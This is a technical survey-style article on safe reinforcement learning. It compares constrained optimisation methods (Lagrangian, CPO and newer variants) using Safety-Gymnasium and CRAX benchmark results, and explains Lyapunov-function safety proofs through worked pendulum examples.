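# Safe reinforcement learning: neurosymbolic, inductive and safe-exploration methods compared

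## What safe reinforcement learning tries to guarantee

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to keep agents that learn by trial and error from causing harm during training, after deployment, or both. In this literature, "safe" can refer to several different guarantees, some much weaker than others, so two papers that both report a safe agent may have established quite different things.

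In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent chooses an action in each state using a rule called its policy, which is often a neural network. The goal of training is to find the policy with the largest total reward over time. At the start the agent does not know what its actions do, so it has to try them, which is called exploration. Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe balancing exploration with using what the agent already knows as a key problem of the field.

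A reinforcement learning agent that starts with no knowledge finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. In a video game this wastes only a moment of computing, but elsewhere it can cause physical damage. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that may ruin its hardware by exceeding its torque limit just once. Conventional algorithms also assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) notes that this assumption fails wherever a catastrophic action leaves no way back.

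### A pendulum that must not fall

The standard small example is the inverted pendulum: a rod with a weight at the top, a hinge at the bottom and a motor at the hinge. The state consists of the angle θ from upright and the angular velocity. The action is the motor's torque u. For a weight of mass m on a light rod of length l, without friction, the angular acceleration is

(g/l) sin θ + u/(m l²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The gravity term grows as the rod leans, so a small lean turns into a fall unless the motor pushes back. In a common variant, the cart-pole, the hinge sits on a cart that the agent pushes left or right, and the agent earns a reward of 1 while the pole stays up.

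Suppose the specification forbids the rod from leaning more than 20 degrees, so each entry into that region counts as a safety violation. A motor with maximum torque u_max can hold the rod still only while m g l sin θ ≤ u_max. If this limit falls at 12 degrees, a rod at rest at 15 degrees has not yet violated the specification, but no available action can stop it from passing 20. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, therefore distinguish the states that satisfy the constraints from the largest feasible safe set inside them. Most of the technical work in safe reinforcement learning goes into finding that smaller set, or a usable part of it.

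### The constrained Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the usual mathematical model of the agent's situation. It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

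A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget d. The problem is to find the policy π that maximises

J_R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]  subject to  J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where E is the average over all the runs that the policy can produce. For the pendulum, c could be 1 at every time step spent beyond 20 degrees and 0 otherwise. A designer could instead subtract a penalty for falling from the reward, but would then have to guess how many seconds of good balancing one fall is worth. The budget sets the limit directly, and Lagrangian methods, the commonest way to solve the problem, adjust the penalty during training until the policy fits the budget.

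The best policy for a constrained MDP may have to randomise. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a mix of actions can exactly meet the safety budget when a fixed choice would exceed it. This poses no mathematical problem, but it is a rather odd notion of safety, since the optimal agent may risk causing harm as long as the average stays within the budget.

### Three strengths of guarantee

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example in which a policy meets its expected damage budget but many individual runs exceed it. The agent can choose "left", which earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was, or "right", which ends the run. With an expected damage budget of 5, the optimal policy chooses left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its average damage is exactly 5, but one run in six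 has none, about a third exceed 5, since (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33, and about 2.6 per cent reach 20 or more.

| Guarantee | Requirement, for a damage limit of 5 | The randomised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expected-cost | Average damage is at most 5 | Meets it exactly |
| High-probability, δ = 0.05 | At least 95% of runs stay within 5 | Fails: about 67% do |
| Worst-case | Every possible run stays within 5 | Fails: damage has no upper limit |

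An agent that counts its damage, goes left five times and then goes right also earns 5 on average, and it never exceeds the limit. In this problem, an agent can meet the worst-case guarantee without giving up any reward, but it must keep a count of past damage. Castellano and colleagues point out that without this count, the only policy that respects the limit in every run goes right at once and earns the least possible reward.

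High-probability guarantees sit between the other two. Wachi and colleagues show that the probability of any violation in a run is at most the expected number of violations, so a designer who wants at most a 1 per cent chance of a fall can set an undiscounted expected-cost budget of 0.01 violating steps per run. However, a policy can meet the 1 per cent target and still exceed this budget. For example, a pendulum policy that falls in one run out of 100 and then lies beyond 20 degrees for 50 time steps has a 0.01 chance of a violation but an expected cost of 0.5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that the two formulations are not equivalent, and they optimise the probability constraint directly.

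Papers attach the probability in "with high probability" to different things. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, define their middle level of safety by the probability that a constraint holds at each time step. If that probability is 0.999 and the steps are independent, only 37 per cent of 1,000-step runs are free of violations. The probability may also apply to the learning procedure rather than the run. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with probability at least 1 − 2δ every policy used in training keeps its expected cost within a budget d. Even when that bound holds, single runs can exceed the budget because the bound applies only to expected cost.

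A worst-case guarantee must hold for every possible outcome, however unlikely. Castellano and colleagues compute the damage allowance each action needs from the worst possible successor state, so a one-in-a-million transition counts as much as a likely one. The method therefore requires knowing which transitions are possible. Their bound for learning this from samples assumes that every possible transition has probability at least μ. With 100 states, 2 actions, μ = 0.001 and a 1 per cent chance of error, the bound requires about 15,200 samples of every state-action pair, including harmful ones, which in practice means using a simulator. Even then, the list of transitions is complete only with probability 0.99, so the resulting guarantee is high-probability rather than worst-case.

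### Safety during training and at deployment

Safe reinforcement learning can require only the final policy to be safe at deployment, or also every policy the agent tries during training. In a constrained MDP, safety during training means that J_C(πₙ) ≤ d must hold for every training episode n, where J_C(πₙ) is the expected cumulative cost of the policy used in that episode and d is the limit.

The second requirement matters when an agent learns on the physical machine, because its early policies are the dangerous ones. In simulation, a pendulum can fall ten thousand times without breaking anything before an engineer copies the policy to a real motor. Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone this way and deployed them without further learning. When learning happens on the machine itself, the most popular algorithms do little to make the early policies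 safe. Castellano and colleagues observe that these methods typically satisfy the constraint only in the limit, after a possibly unbounded number of violations. Goodall and colleagues describe policies that move in and out of the permitted region as the penalty adjusts.

Safe training has to start from prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues state that nobody can certify any policy as safe without some assumption about the unknown dynamics. In their proof, they assume that at least one policy stays within budget, with a margin to spare, under all the dynamics that seem plausible at the outset. For the pendulum, someone would have to supply a clumsy but reliable balancing controller before learning began. The initial safe policies also limit what the agent can learn. The result covers only policies that the agent can reach from them by a continuous path of safe policies, so a better policy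 stays out of reach if unsafe policies separate it from the initial ones.

A good safety record in training does not guarantee safety at deployment. For example, if the weight on the rod is heavier at deployment, a guarantee based on the training dynamics no longer applies. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees during both training and deployment.

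### Two meanings of "inductive"

The older sense of "inductive" refers to proof by induction over time steps. To show that the pendulum never falls, one finds a set of states that contains every starting state and no forbidden state, and in which the policy's action always leads to another state in the set. The pendulum is in the set at step 0, and if it is in the set at step t, it is also in the set at step t + 1, so it never reaches a forbidden state. Such a set is called an inductive invariant. Kushwaha and Biron define safety in continuous time similarly, as forward invariance, meaning that trajectories that begin in the safe set stay there.

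An invariant that keeps the rod within 20 degrees must allow less outward speed as the rod leans further. The set of all states within 20 degrees usually fails as an invariant because it ignores speed. A rod at 19 degrees that moves outward at 40 degrees per second reaches 21 degrees in a twentieth of a second.

The other sense of induction is learning general rules from examples. Given records of runs that ended well or badly, a program might learn the rule "if the rod leans right and is moving right, do not push it further right". Inductive logic programming (ILP) does this with formal logic. A rule learned this way is a generalisation that the next example may refute, whereas mathematical induction is a form of deduction, so its conclusion is certain if the premises hold.

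### The main families of methods

Six families recur in the literature:

- Constrained optimisation trains the policy for reward while holding its average cost to a budget.
- Methods with Lyapunov and barrier functions use a function of the state whose change at each step proves that the system stays stable or stays inside a safe set.
- Safe exploration with learned dynamics fits a model to data, keeps track of the model's uncertainty, and restricts the agent to policies that look safe under all the models still plausible.
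- A shield checks each action against a model of the environment and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones.
- Neurosymbolic methods combine a neural network with explicit programs or logical rules, which are easier to inspect and sometimes to verify.
- ILP learns the safety rules themselves from examples, within a set of permitted rules.

Stronger safety guarantees generally require more knowledge in advance. According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the main advantage of soft constraints, which only steer the agent towards safety, is that they need no explicit model of the agent or its environment.

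### What each kind of evidence can show

Benchmarks count violations on a shared set of simulated tasks, which makes methods comparable, but they are poor at detecting rare failures. A policy that falls once in 100 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a fall, so 300 clean runs rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take about three million clean runs. Average cost, a common headline figure, also hides the spread that Castellano and colleagues found.

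A proof is attractive because it can cover infinitely many runs, including those nobody has tried. But Brunke and colleagues stress that safety guarantees come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem, and the program that is actually run may not satisfy those assumptions. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their robot experiments break some of the assumptions in their theorems. The theorem of Vignola and colleagues can require a very large number of sampled models, though they found that far fewer were enough in practice. In such cases the proof gives good reason to expect the deployed system to be safe, but does not guarantee it.

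To find out which component of a method is responsible for a result, researchers need to change one component and hold the rest fixed. Vignola and colleagues compared their algorithm, which applies the cost limit to every sampled model of the dynamics, with a version that applies it only to the average model. On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, the full algorithm stayed within the limit throughout training over five random seeds, while the average-model version exceeded it on both tasks. This is decent evidence that accounting for model uncertainty prevented the violations, but the experiment covers only two simple simulated tasks and doesn't show how far the effect carries over to harder ones.

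Robot trials can test conditions that simulators leave out. The same group ran a version of the method on a remote-controlled race car, at 60 control steps per second and with delays in both steering and position tracking. They measured cost as the kinetic energy lost in collisions with an obstacle. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed within its safety limit. However, the result comes from three seeds, which can reveal a gross failure but are too few to show that failures are rare.

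Incident reports describe harm or near misses in real use. One report shows that a failure can happen, but estimating the failure rate also requires a count of the runs without incidents, and people may never report minor cases. Reports are still the most likely place to find harms that no specification listed. For example, a proof that the rod never leans more than 20 degrees doesn't rule out the rod hitting a technician's hand at 10 degrees.

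## Benchmark measurements of constrained optimisation

Much of the measured evidence on safe reinforcement learning comes from constrained optimisation. Its usual baselines are the Lagrangian method and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which researchers working on shields and verified programs also use for comparison. Both methods aim to guarantee a limit on expected cost, and neither needs a model of the environment.

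### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method turns the budget into a price. It looks for a policy π and a number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, that solve

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π:  J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent earns r(s, a) − λc(s, a) at each step, so any standard algorithm can work on it. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret λ as the price of violating the constraint. After each batch of runs the algorithm measures the average cost and updates

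λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − d))

where α is a step size. Suppose the budget is 25, for example 25 time steps per run in which the pendulum leans beyond 20 degrees. If the current policy averages 40 and α is 0.01, λ rises by 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15. Every time step beyond 20 degrees now costs the agent 0.15 more reward than before. If the policy averages 10, λ falls by the same amount, though never below 0.

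This rule reacts only to violations that have already happened. Suppose the pendulum policy would keep to its budget at λ = 1.5, and training starts at λ = 0. If the average cost stays at 40, λ takes ten updates to reach 1.5, and the policy is over budget throughout. λ then tends to overshoot, because it keeps rising while the policy adapts. The cost drops well below 25, λ falls again, and eventually the reward term pulls the policy back over the limit. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, give this as one likely cause of the oscillations in Lagrangian training. They also suggest a second cause, which is that the networks that predict reward learn mostly from states outside the safe set or near its edge, so their predictions inside it may be unreliable.

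Castellano and colleagues point out that such methods satisfy the constraint only in the limit, which follows from the theory behind them. Under strong duality, the penalised problem and the original one have the same optimal value. The policy and multiplier then solve the constrained MDP once they converge, but a neural network trained for a finite time may not converge.

A common fix is to update λ with a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, a method from control engineering. In the plain update, λ is in effect a running total of past overshoots. The PID controller adds one term for the current overshoot and one for how fast the cost is changing, so λ rises as soon as the cost does and falls sooner when the cost falls.

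### Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO, which dates from 2017, tries to keep every policy close to the budget during training. It changes the policy in small steps and, before each step, predicts the new policy's cost from data that the current policy π_k collected. The prediction uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), the extra future cost of taking action a in state s compared with following π_k. The following identity is exact:

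J_C(π) = J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here the average is over the states that the new policy π visits and the actions it takes. Those states are unknown before π is run, so CPO uses the states that π_k visited instead. It then searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward, subject to a predicted cost of at most d and an average KL divergence from π_k of at most δ. KL divergence measures how differently two policies choose actions, and the policies within δ of π_k form the trust region.

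Inside the trust region the two policies visit similar states, which limits the error from the substitution. If a step solves this problem exactly, the new policy satisfies

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the new policy's average cost advantage, in absolute value, in the state where it is largest. The bound is very loose at ordinary settings. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400ε, so even an ε of 0.1 allows the policy to exceed its budget by 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy whatever can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and the bound then rules out nothing.

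In practice CPO doesn't solve the problem exactly either. It replaces the predicted reward and cost with straight-line approximations around the current network weights θ_k, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one:

maximise gᵀ(θ − θ_k)
subject to  J_C(π_k) − d + bᵀ(θ − θ_k) ≤ 0  and  ½(θ − θ_k)ᵀH(θ − θ_k) ≤ δ

The vectors g and b are the gradients of predicted reward and predicted cost, and H is the Fisher information matrix, which describes the curvature of the KL divergence. The linear approximation of the cost ignores curvature, so if π_k has a cost of 24 and the predicted cost after the step is 25, the true cost could well be 28. The gradients are also estimated from a limited number of runs. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the approximations and the inversion of H occasionally lead to inappropriate updates. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization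 for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) likewise attributes CPO's suboptimal performance to approximation errors. If a bad update puts the policy far above the cost limit, there may be no step within the trust region that brings it back. CPO then takes steps that only reduce cost, and it can need several.

### Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium

OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 as a set of simulated tasks that return a cost separately from the reward. A point-shaped robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box in an arena full of hazards. Its measures were the average reward per episode, the average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate distinguishes methods that end with equally safe policies but commit very different numbers of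 violations during training.

Safety-Gymnasium, the 2023 successor to Safety Gym, adds more robots, camera input, multi-agent tasks and velocity tasks. In the velocity tasks, a robot receives more reward for running faster but incurs a cost above a speed limit. In the navigation tasks, it incurs a cost when it enters a hazard zone, touches a pillar or displaces a fragile vase. Ji and colleagues divide the cost per episode by the limit of 25, so a score above 1 exceeds the limit. They divide the reward by that of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that ignores cost.

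They also ran OpenAI's original implementations to check their own code. The table gives the resulting cost scores on four navigation tasks, where "PPO-Lagrangian" means PPO plus the multiplier update.

| Task | CPO, OpenAI code | CPO, Ji and colleagues' code | PPO-Lagrangian, OpenAI code | PPO-Lagrangian, Ji and colleagues' code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, buttons | 3.65 | 1.75 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
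| Car, goals | 2.49 | 1.63 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Point, buttons | 3.01 | 1.61 | 0.96 | 1.32 |
| Point, goals | 1.99 | 1.10 | 0.77 | 1.50 |

With OpenAI's code, CPO's costs are two to almost four times the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian stays within it on every task. With the newer code, CPO's costs are roughly half as large, PPO-Lagrangian exceeds the limit on two tasks, and the order of the two methods reverses on the last task. A reader therefore can't tell from a poor benchmark score alone how much is due to the CPO algorithm and how much to its implementation.

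On the full set of 20 single-agent navigation tasks, again with the newer code, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was within the limit on 14 tasks and CPO's on 8. CPO obtained about 0.67 of PPO's reward on average, compared with 0.36 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the six velocity tasks, CPO stayed within the limit on all six and PPO-Lagrangian on five. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on these tasks was 98 per cent lower than PPO's, and its reward was 45 per cent lower. Another Lagrangian variant reached 2.38 times the limit on the humanoid in Ji and colleagues' results, although they write that all the safe algorithms meet the limit on the velocity tasks.

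During training, the costs of both methods oscillated, but PPO-Lagrangian spent more time far above or far below the limit, while CPO stayed nearer to it. PPO-Lagrangian's larger swings are consistent with the lag in λ.

A low cost score alone is a poor sign of success in these tasks, because a robot that achieves almost nothing can easily avoid the hazards. When the four-legged robot had to reach goals, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost score of 0.00 but a reward of only 0.05.

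### CRAX

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) ran both simulation and learning on a graphics processor and reached 25 to 180 times the peak simulation speed of Safety-Gymnasium. That let them train each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds (a seed fixes the random numbers in one training run) on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The budget was again 25 per episode. They left out CPO; the most similar of the seven safe methods they tested is FOCOPS, which also uses a trust region but doesn't have to invert H.

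In the table, "within budget" is the share of the 24 task-level combinations where the final policy's average cost was below 25. A "win" is the highest reward among the methods within budget.

| Method | Treatment of cost | Within budget | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Learned price λ | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | Trust region | 83% | 6 |
| PPO-PID | λ set by a PID controller | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | Penalty that grows while the policy is over budget | 71% | 8 |
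| CRPO | Reward steps when within budget, cost steps otherwise | 58% | 3 |
| PPOCost | Fixed price | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | Remaining budget added to the state | 25% | 1 |
| PPO | None | 12% | 2 |

PPO-Lagrangian has the best safety record but often earns less reward as a result. On the hardest version of the goal task, it earned a reward of 7.0 at a cost of 18.8, while P3O earned 56.0 at a cost of 23.5. Both costs are within budget, so most of the reward that PPO-Lagrangian gave up was not needed to meet the specification.

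The percentages are less decisive than they look, partly because they count every failure equally. PPO-PID's five failures were all average costs between 25.2 and 26.5, which is about what one would expect from a method that steers towards 25. PPO-Sauté's average cost of 480 on the easiest humanoid velocity task also counts as one failure. Even PPO stayed within budget on two of the eight easiest tasks, so those two are weak tests of how well a method handles cost.

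Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far four of the methods exceeded the budget during training. On the easiest humanoid velocity task, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O all exceeded the budget in training but finished within it. P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself. Episodes on that task last at most 2,000 steps, so 500 million steps make at least 250,000 episodes, and P3O's total excess comes to more than six million units of cost. PPO-PID exceeded the budget by less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either did so, which is decent evidence that the PID terms work as intended.

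### Newer variants

Hazra and colleagues argue that most penalty methods act too late, because the penalty starts only once the policy is over budget. Their algorithm, IP3O, also gives the policy a small bonus for being under budget. If x is the predicted cost minus the budget, the term added to the training loss is a multiple η of

x when x ≥ 0, and m(e^(x/m) − 1) when x < 0

so a violation is penalised in proportion to its size, while the bonus levels off at m and the agent gains little by being extremely cautious. With a cost limit of 25, IP3O had the lowest total violations on two of three benchmark suites and came close to the lowest on the third. However, Hazra and colleagues used a different m for each suite (0.5, 0.1 and 1.0), and at 0.1 the policy often broke the limit. Their proof that the penalised problem has the same solution as the original also requires η to be at least as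 large as the optimal λ, which nobody knows in advance.

SGPC, the method of Liu and colleagues, addresses the problem of the falling multiplier λ. During training, it tries 15 to 63 small random changes to the policy's action in each sampled state, picks the one that best balances a small correction against a lower predicted cost, and trains the policy towards the corrected action. A second multiplier sets the strength of this pull. Unlike λ, it doesn't fall when the policy becomes safe, so the pull returns at full strength if the policy becomes unsafe again.

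Liu and colleagues tested SGPC on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25, using five seeds and 100 test episodes per seed. A version built on SAC, an algorithm that reuses old data, kept its average cost within the limit on all eight tasks, and its highest average was 14.4. The plain Lagrangian version of SAC exceeded the limit on four tasks. CPO exceeded it on six, with averages from 29.6 to 61.1. Liu and colleagues caution that methods like CPO, which learn only from the current policy's data, may need more than the one to three million training steps they allowed. That seems to explain low reward better than high cost, because CPO is supposed to control cost throughout training.

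Tighter cost limits made the older methods erratic. On the one-legged hopper, a Lagrangian method built on TD3 averaged a cost of 7 with a limit of 15, but 390 with a limit of 5. SGPC's two versions averaged 0 and 0.5 with the limit of 5.

### What a score of 25 allows

A cost limit of 25 in a 1,000-step episode lets a robot spend 2.5 per cent of its time in a hazard if each step there has a cost of 1. The better optimisers use nearly all of this allowance. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost on the easiest CRAX goal task was 24.9.

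The limit also applies only to the average cost. On the task where a car must reach goals, the SAC version of SGPC had an average cost of 13.0 and a standard deviation of 18.5. Some episodes must have exceeded the limit of 25, because the standard deviation could be at most 12.5 if every episode's cost were between 0 and 25.

Setting the budget to zero is not an easy fix, because the policy is then likely to do very little. Costs are never negative, so with d = 0 the multiplier can rise but never fall, and each accidental violation permanently increases the penalty. The equivalence proof of Hazra and colleagues also assumes that some policy has a cost strictly below the budget, which is impossible at zero. Even a moderate cut to the budget reduces reward. Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian lost much more reward when they cut the budget from 25 to 15 than it gained when they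 raised it to 35.

The hazards are mild. Many are zones on the floor that the robot crosses unharmed, and it locates them with simulated range sensors. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that results may not transfer well to complex real applications. When Tomilin and colleagues changed only the robot's perception, replacing the sensor readings with camera images, no method learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, rewards fell and the cost limit was harder to meet.

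Reward rankings depend heavily on tuning. PPO has a setting that caps how much an update may change the probability of an action. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1, PPO-Lagrangian's reward on the easiest box-pushing task rose from 25 to 81, while its cost barely changed. FOCOPS scored 50 on that task with its default settings. PPO-Lagrangian's low rewards in the main comparison may therefore partly reflect a default value unrelated to safety. Its cost seems less sensitive to tuning, since it stayed close to the limit under nearly all the settings they tried. Changing a single parameter of PPO-Sauté, however, reduced its cost on the goal task from about 100 to almost zero, along with its reward.

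Using few seeds makes these results harder to interpret. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest tasks and checked how precise the averages would be with fewer. The 95 per cent confidence interval was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. Ji and colleagues report using three seeds for their code comparison. If their tasks are about as noisy, the scores of 1.10 for CPO and 1.50 for PPO-Lagrangian on the point-goal task don't establish which method is safer there.

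### The case for doing without a model

Defenders of constrained optimisation can answer that the alternatives require information an engineer often doesn't have, such as equations of motion or an invariant for a humanoid with 17 motors and 376 sensor values. Adding a budget to PPO requires only one measured number to update λ and, usually, one more network to predict cost. On the easiest humanoid velocity task, PPO-Lagrangian's final policy had an average cost of 12, against 1,153 for PPO, and earned a little under half of PPO's reward. This is a large reduction in unsafe behaviour, though the method doesn't prove that the policy is safe.

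The claim to need no model is true of the algorithm but less true of the whole project. At 0.015 seconds per step, 500 million steps on a physical humanoid would take 87 days of continuous running, during which the robot would fall and exceed its speed limit. Training on this scale therefore takes place in a simulator, which is itself a model that somebody had to build. This requirement is still lighter than that of most proofs, because the algorithm only has to sample from the simulator, not reason about its equations.

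The CRAX results are also weak evidence that these methods scale to large networks, since the policies have only four layers of 32 units. Ji and colleagues point instead to work on language models, where researchers have used safe reinforcement learning to reduce toxic output. The Lagrangian method suits large networks better than CPO does. For a network with a million weights, CPO's matrix H would have a trillion entries, so programs have to approximate its effect, while the Lagrangian method adds only one λ per constraint.

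## Proofs from Lyapunov and barrier functions

The Lagrangian method reacts to violations after they happen, and CPO's bound is usually too loose to rule them out. Lyapunov and barrier functions can be used to prove in advance that a policy is safe. Each function assigns a number to every state and comes with a limit on how that number may change in one step. If the limit holds at every step, the policy is safe for the whole run, however long it is.

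### The pendulum's energy

A pendulum on a hinge with friction loses energy as it swings and cannot gain any, so it comes to rest at the bottom. We can show this without calculating the pendulum's path.

For an upright pendulum gravity pulls the wrong way, but a strong motor can reverse its effect. Let ω be the angular velocity, and suppose the controller applies the torque

u = −2mgl sin θ − kω

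with k > 0. The angular acceleration is then −(g/l) sin θ − kω/(ml²), so the rod behaves like a hanging pendulum with friction, turned upside down. The energy of that imaginary pendulum is

V = ½ml²ω² + mgl(1 − cos θ)

V is zero when the rod is upright and still, and positive in every other state. It changes at the rate −kω², so it never rises. These properties make V a Lyapunov function. Kushwaha and Biron note that a rate that is never positive doesn't alone prove that the system settles at its target. Here the rate is zero whenever the rod is still, but unless the rod hangs straight down, the torque sets it moving again and V keeps falling.

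The same function gives a safe set. V must be at least mgl(1 − cos 20°) for the rod to lean by 20 degrees, so a rod that starts near upright with a lower V can never lean that far. For a one-metre rod, this allows a speed of up to about 62 degrees per second when upright. But the proof assumes that the motor can deliver the required torque. A motor that can hold the rod only up to 12 degrees can't supply even the first term of that torque once the rod leans by more than about 6 degrees.

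Reinforcement learning uses Lyapunov functions for two purposes. In stability proofs, the function measures how far the system is from its target and has to fall over time. In proofs that a policy stays within a cost budget, the function is an upper bound on future cost, and at each step it has to fall, on average, by at least the cost just incurred.

### Learning among stabilising controllers

Perkins and Barto (2002) pursued stability in what Kushwaha and Biron describe as the earliest work to combine Lyapunov functions with reinforcement learning. They built a Lyapunov function by hand and used it to design several controllers for a pendulum. The agent learned only when to switch between them. Every available choice makes the function decrease, so the stability guarantee holds for any switching policy, including the arbitrary one at the start of training. The agent also learned faster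 in their experiments.

This arrangement is appealing because the proof doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. But someone has to find the function and build the controllers first, and the agent can only do what the controllers allow.

### A Lyapunov function for a cost budget

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute the function from the constrained MDP instead of designing it by hand. Their method starts from a baseline policy π_B whose expected cost is already within the budget d. In their setting every run ends within a fixed number of steps, and costs are not discounted. A function L is a Lyapunov function for this baseline if it is never negative, is zero once the run has ended, is at most d in the starting state s₀, and satisfies

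c(s) + Σₐ π_B(a | s) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) L(s′) ≤ L(s)

in every other state s. One can think of L(s) as money set aside in state s. It has to cover the cost due now plus the average amount needed in the next state. Applying the inequality again at the next state, and so on to the end of the run, shows that L(s₀) covers the whole expected cost. Since L(s₀) ≤ d, the policy is within budget.

The argument also works for any other policy that satisfies the inequality with the same L. This turns one constraint on the whole run into a separate constraint in each state, which an algorithm can check when it picks an action.

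The simplest choice for L(s) is the baseline's own expected future cost. This gives a valid proof but leaves no room to spend more than the baseline. Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 2, the budget is 5 and runs last 10 steps on average. Then 3 units of the budget are unused. Chow and colleagues spend them through an auxiliary cost ε, which they add to the real cost when they compute L. If ε is the same in every state, the largest value that fits is

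ε = (d − J_C(π_B)) / E[run length] = (5 − 2)/10 = 0.3

so that L(s₀) = 2 + 10 × 0.3 = 5, exactly the budget.

Let Q_L(s, a) be the real and auxiliary cost of the current step plus the average L in the state that follows action a. The condition on a new policy π becomes

Σₐ (π(a | s) − π_B(a | s)) Q_L(s, a) ≤ ε

This constraint is linear in the action probabilities. Suppose the baseline always takes a detour with Q_L = 4, while a shortcut past a hazard has Q_L = 5. The new policy may take the shortcut with a probability of at most 0.3. If the shortcut had Q_L = 4.2, the policy could take it every time. L includes 0.3 for each remaining step, so an action that makes the run longer gets a higher Q_L, and the agent can't gain extra budget by prolonging the run.

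In the general version, ε can vary by state and is chosen to make the sum of its values as large as possible. Chow and colleagues show that the solution puts the entire spare budget on the state that the baseline visits least. If the baseline visits that state once in ten runs, ε would be 30 there and zero everywhere else. This seems a poor way to give the agent useful freedom, and their versions for large problems use a constant ε.

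The resulting guarantee is about expected cost. However, the designer can add to the state a record of whether the run has entered a forbidden state, and assign a cost of 1 only the first time it does. The expected cost then equals the probability of any violation, so the budget limits that probability.

### Safe policy iteration and safe value iteration

Safe policy iteration repeats three steps:

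1. Compute L for the current policy, including the auxiliary cost.
2. In each state, solve a small linear program for the action probabilities with the best predicted reward that satisfy the local constraint.
3. Make the result the new baseline.

If the first policy is within budget, every later policy is too, and the expected reward never falls. Safe value iteration also keeps every policy within budget, but it updates the predicted rewards one step at a time instead of fully evaluating each policy, and recomputes L as it goes.

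These safety results assume a known model and exact calculations, but they don't require the baseline to be any good at the task. Reaching the best policy is a different matter. The main theorem of Chow and colleagues states that the permitted policies include an optimal one if the baseline is already close enough to it. Among other things, the total variation distance between the two policies, which is the share of probability that they assign to different actions, must in every state be at most

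(d − J_C(π_B)) / (2T²c_max)

where T is the maximum run length and c_max is the largest cost per step. If all runs in the example last exactly 10 steps and c_max is 1, the limit is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. For runs of up to 200 steps and a budget of 5, it is at most about 1 in 16,000. The theorem therefore applies to hardly any baseline that still has much to learn. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify and that the two algorithms have no guarantee of optimality.

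In experiments, the algorithms did better than this theory would suggest. An agent had to reach a goal on a 25 × 25 grid, where each step on an obstacle used 1 unit of the safety budget and 5 per cent of moves went in a random direction. Safe policy iteration stayed within budget and earned good rewards at obstacle densities from 0 to 50 per cent. Safe value iteration also stayed within budget, but its rewards fell as obstacles became denser. The Lagrangian method was nearly optimal in most settings but began to exceed the budget on the denser grids.

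An older way to get a safe policy is to divide the budget equally among the steps. With a budget of 5 and 200 steps, each step's expected cost could be at most 0.025, even if the agent had incurred no cost so far. These policies were safe in the grid but hardly better than the baseline. The Lyapunov method is less restrictive because its limit in each state depends on the cost of the baseline's actions there.

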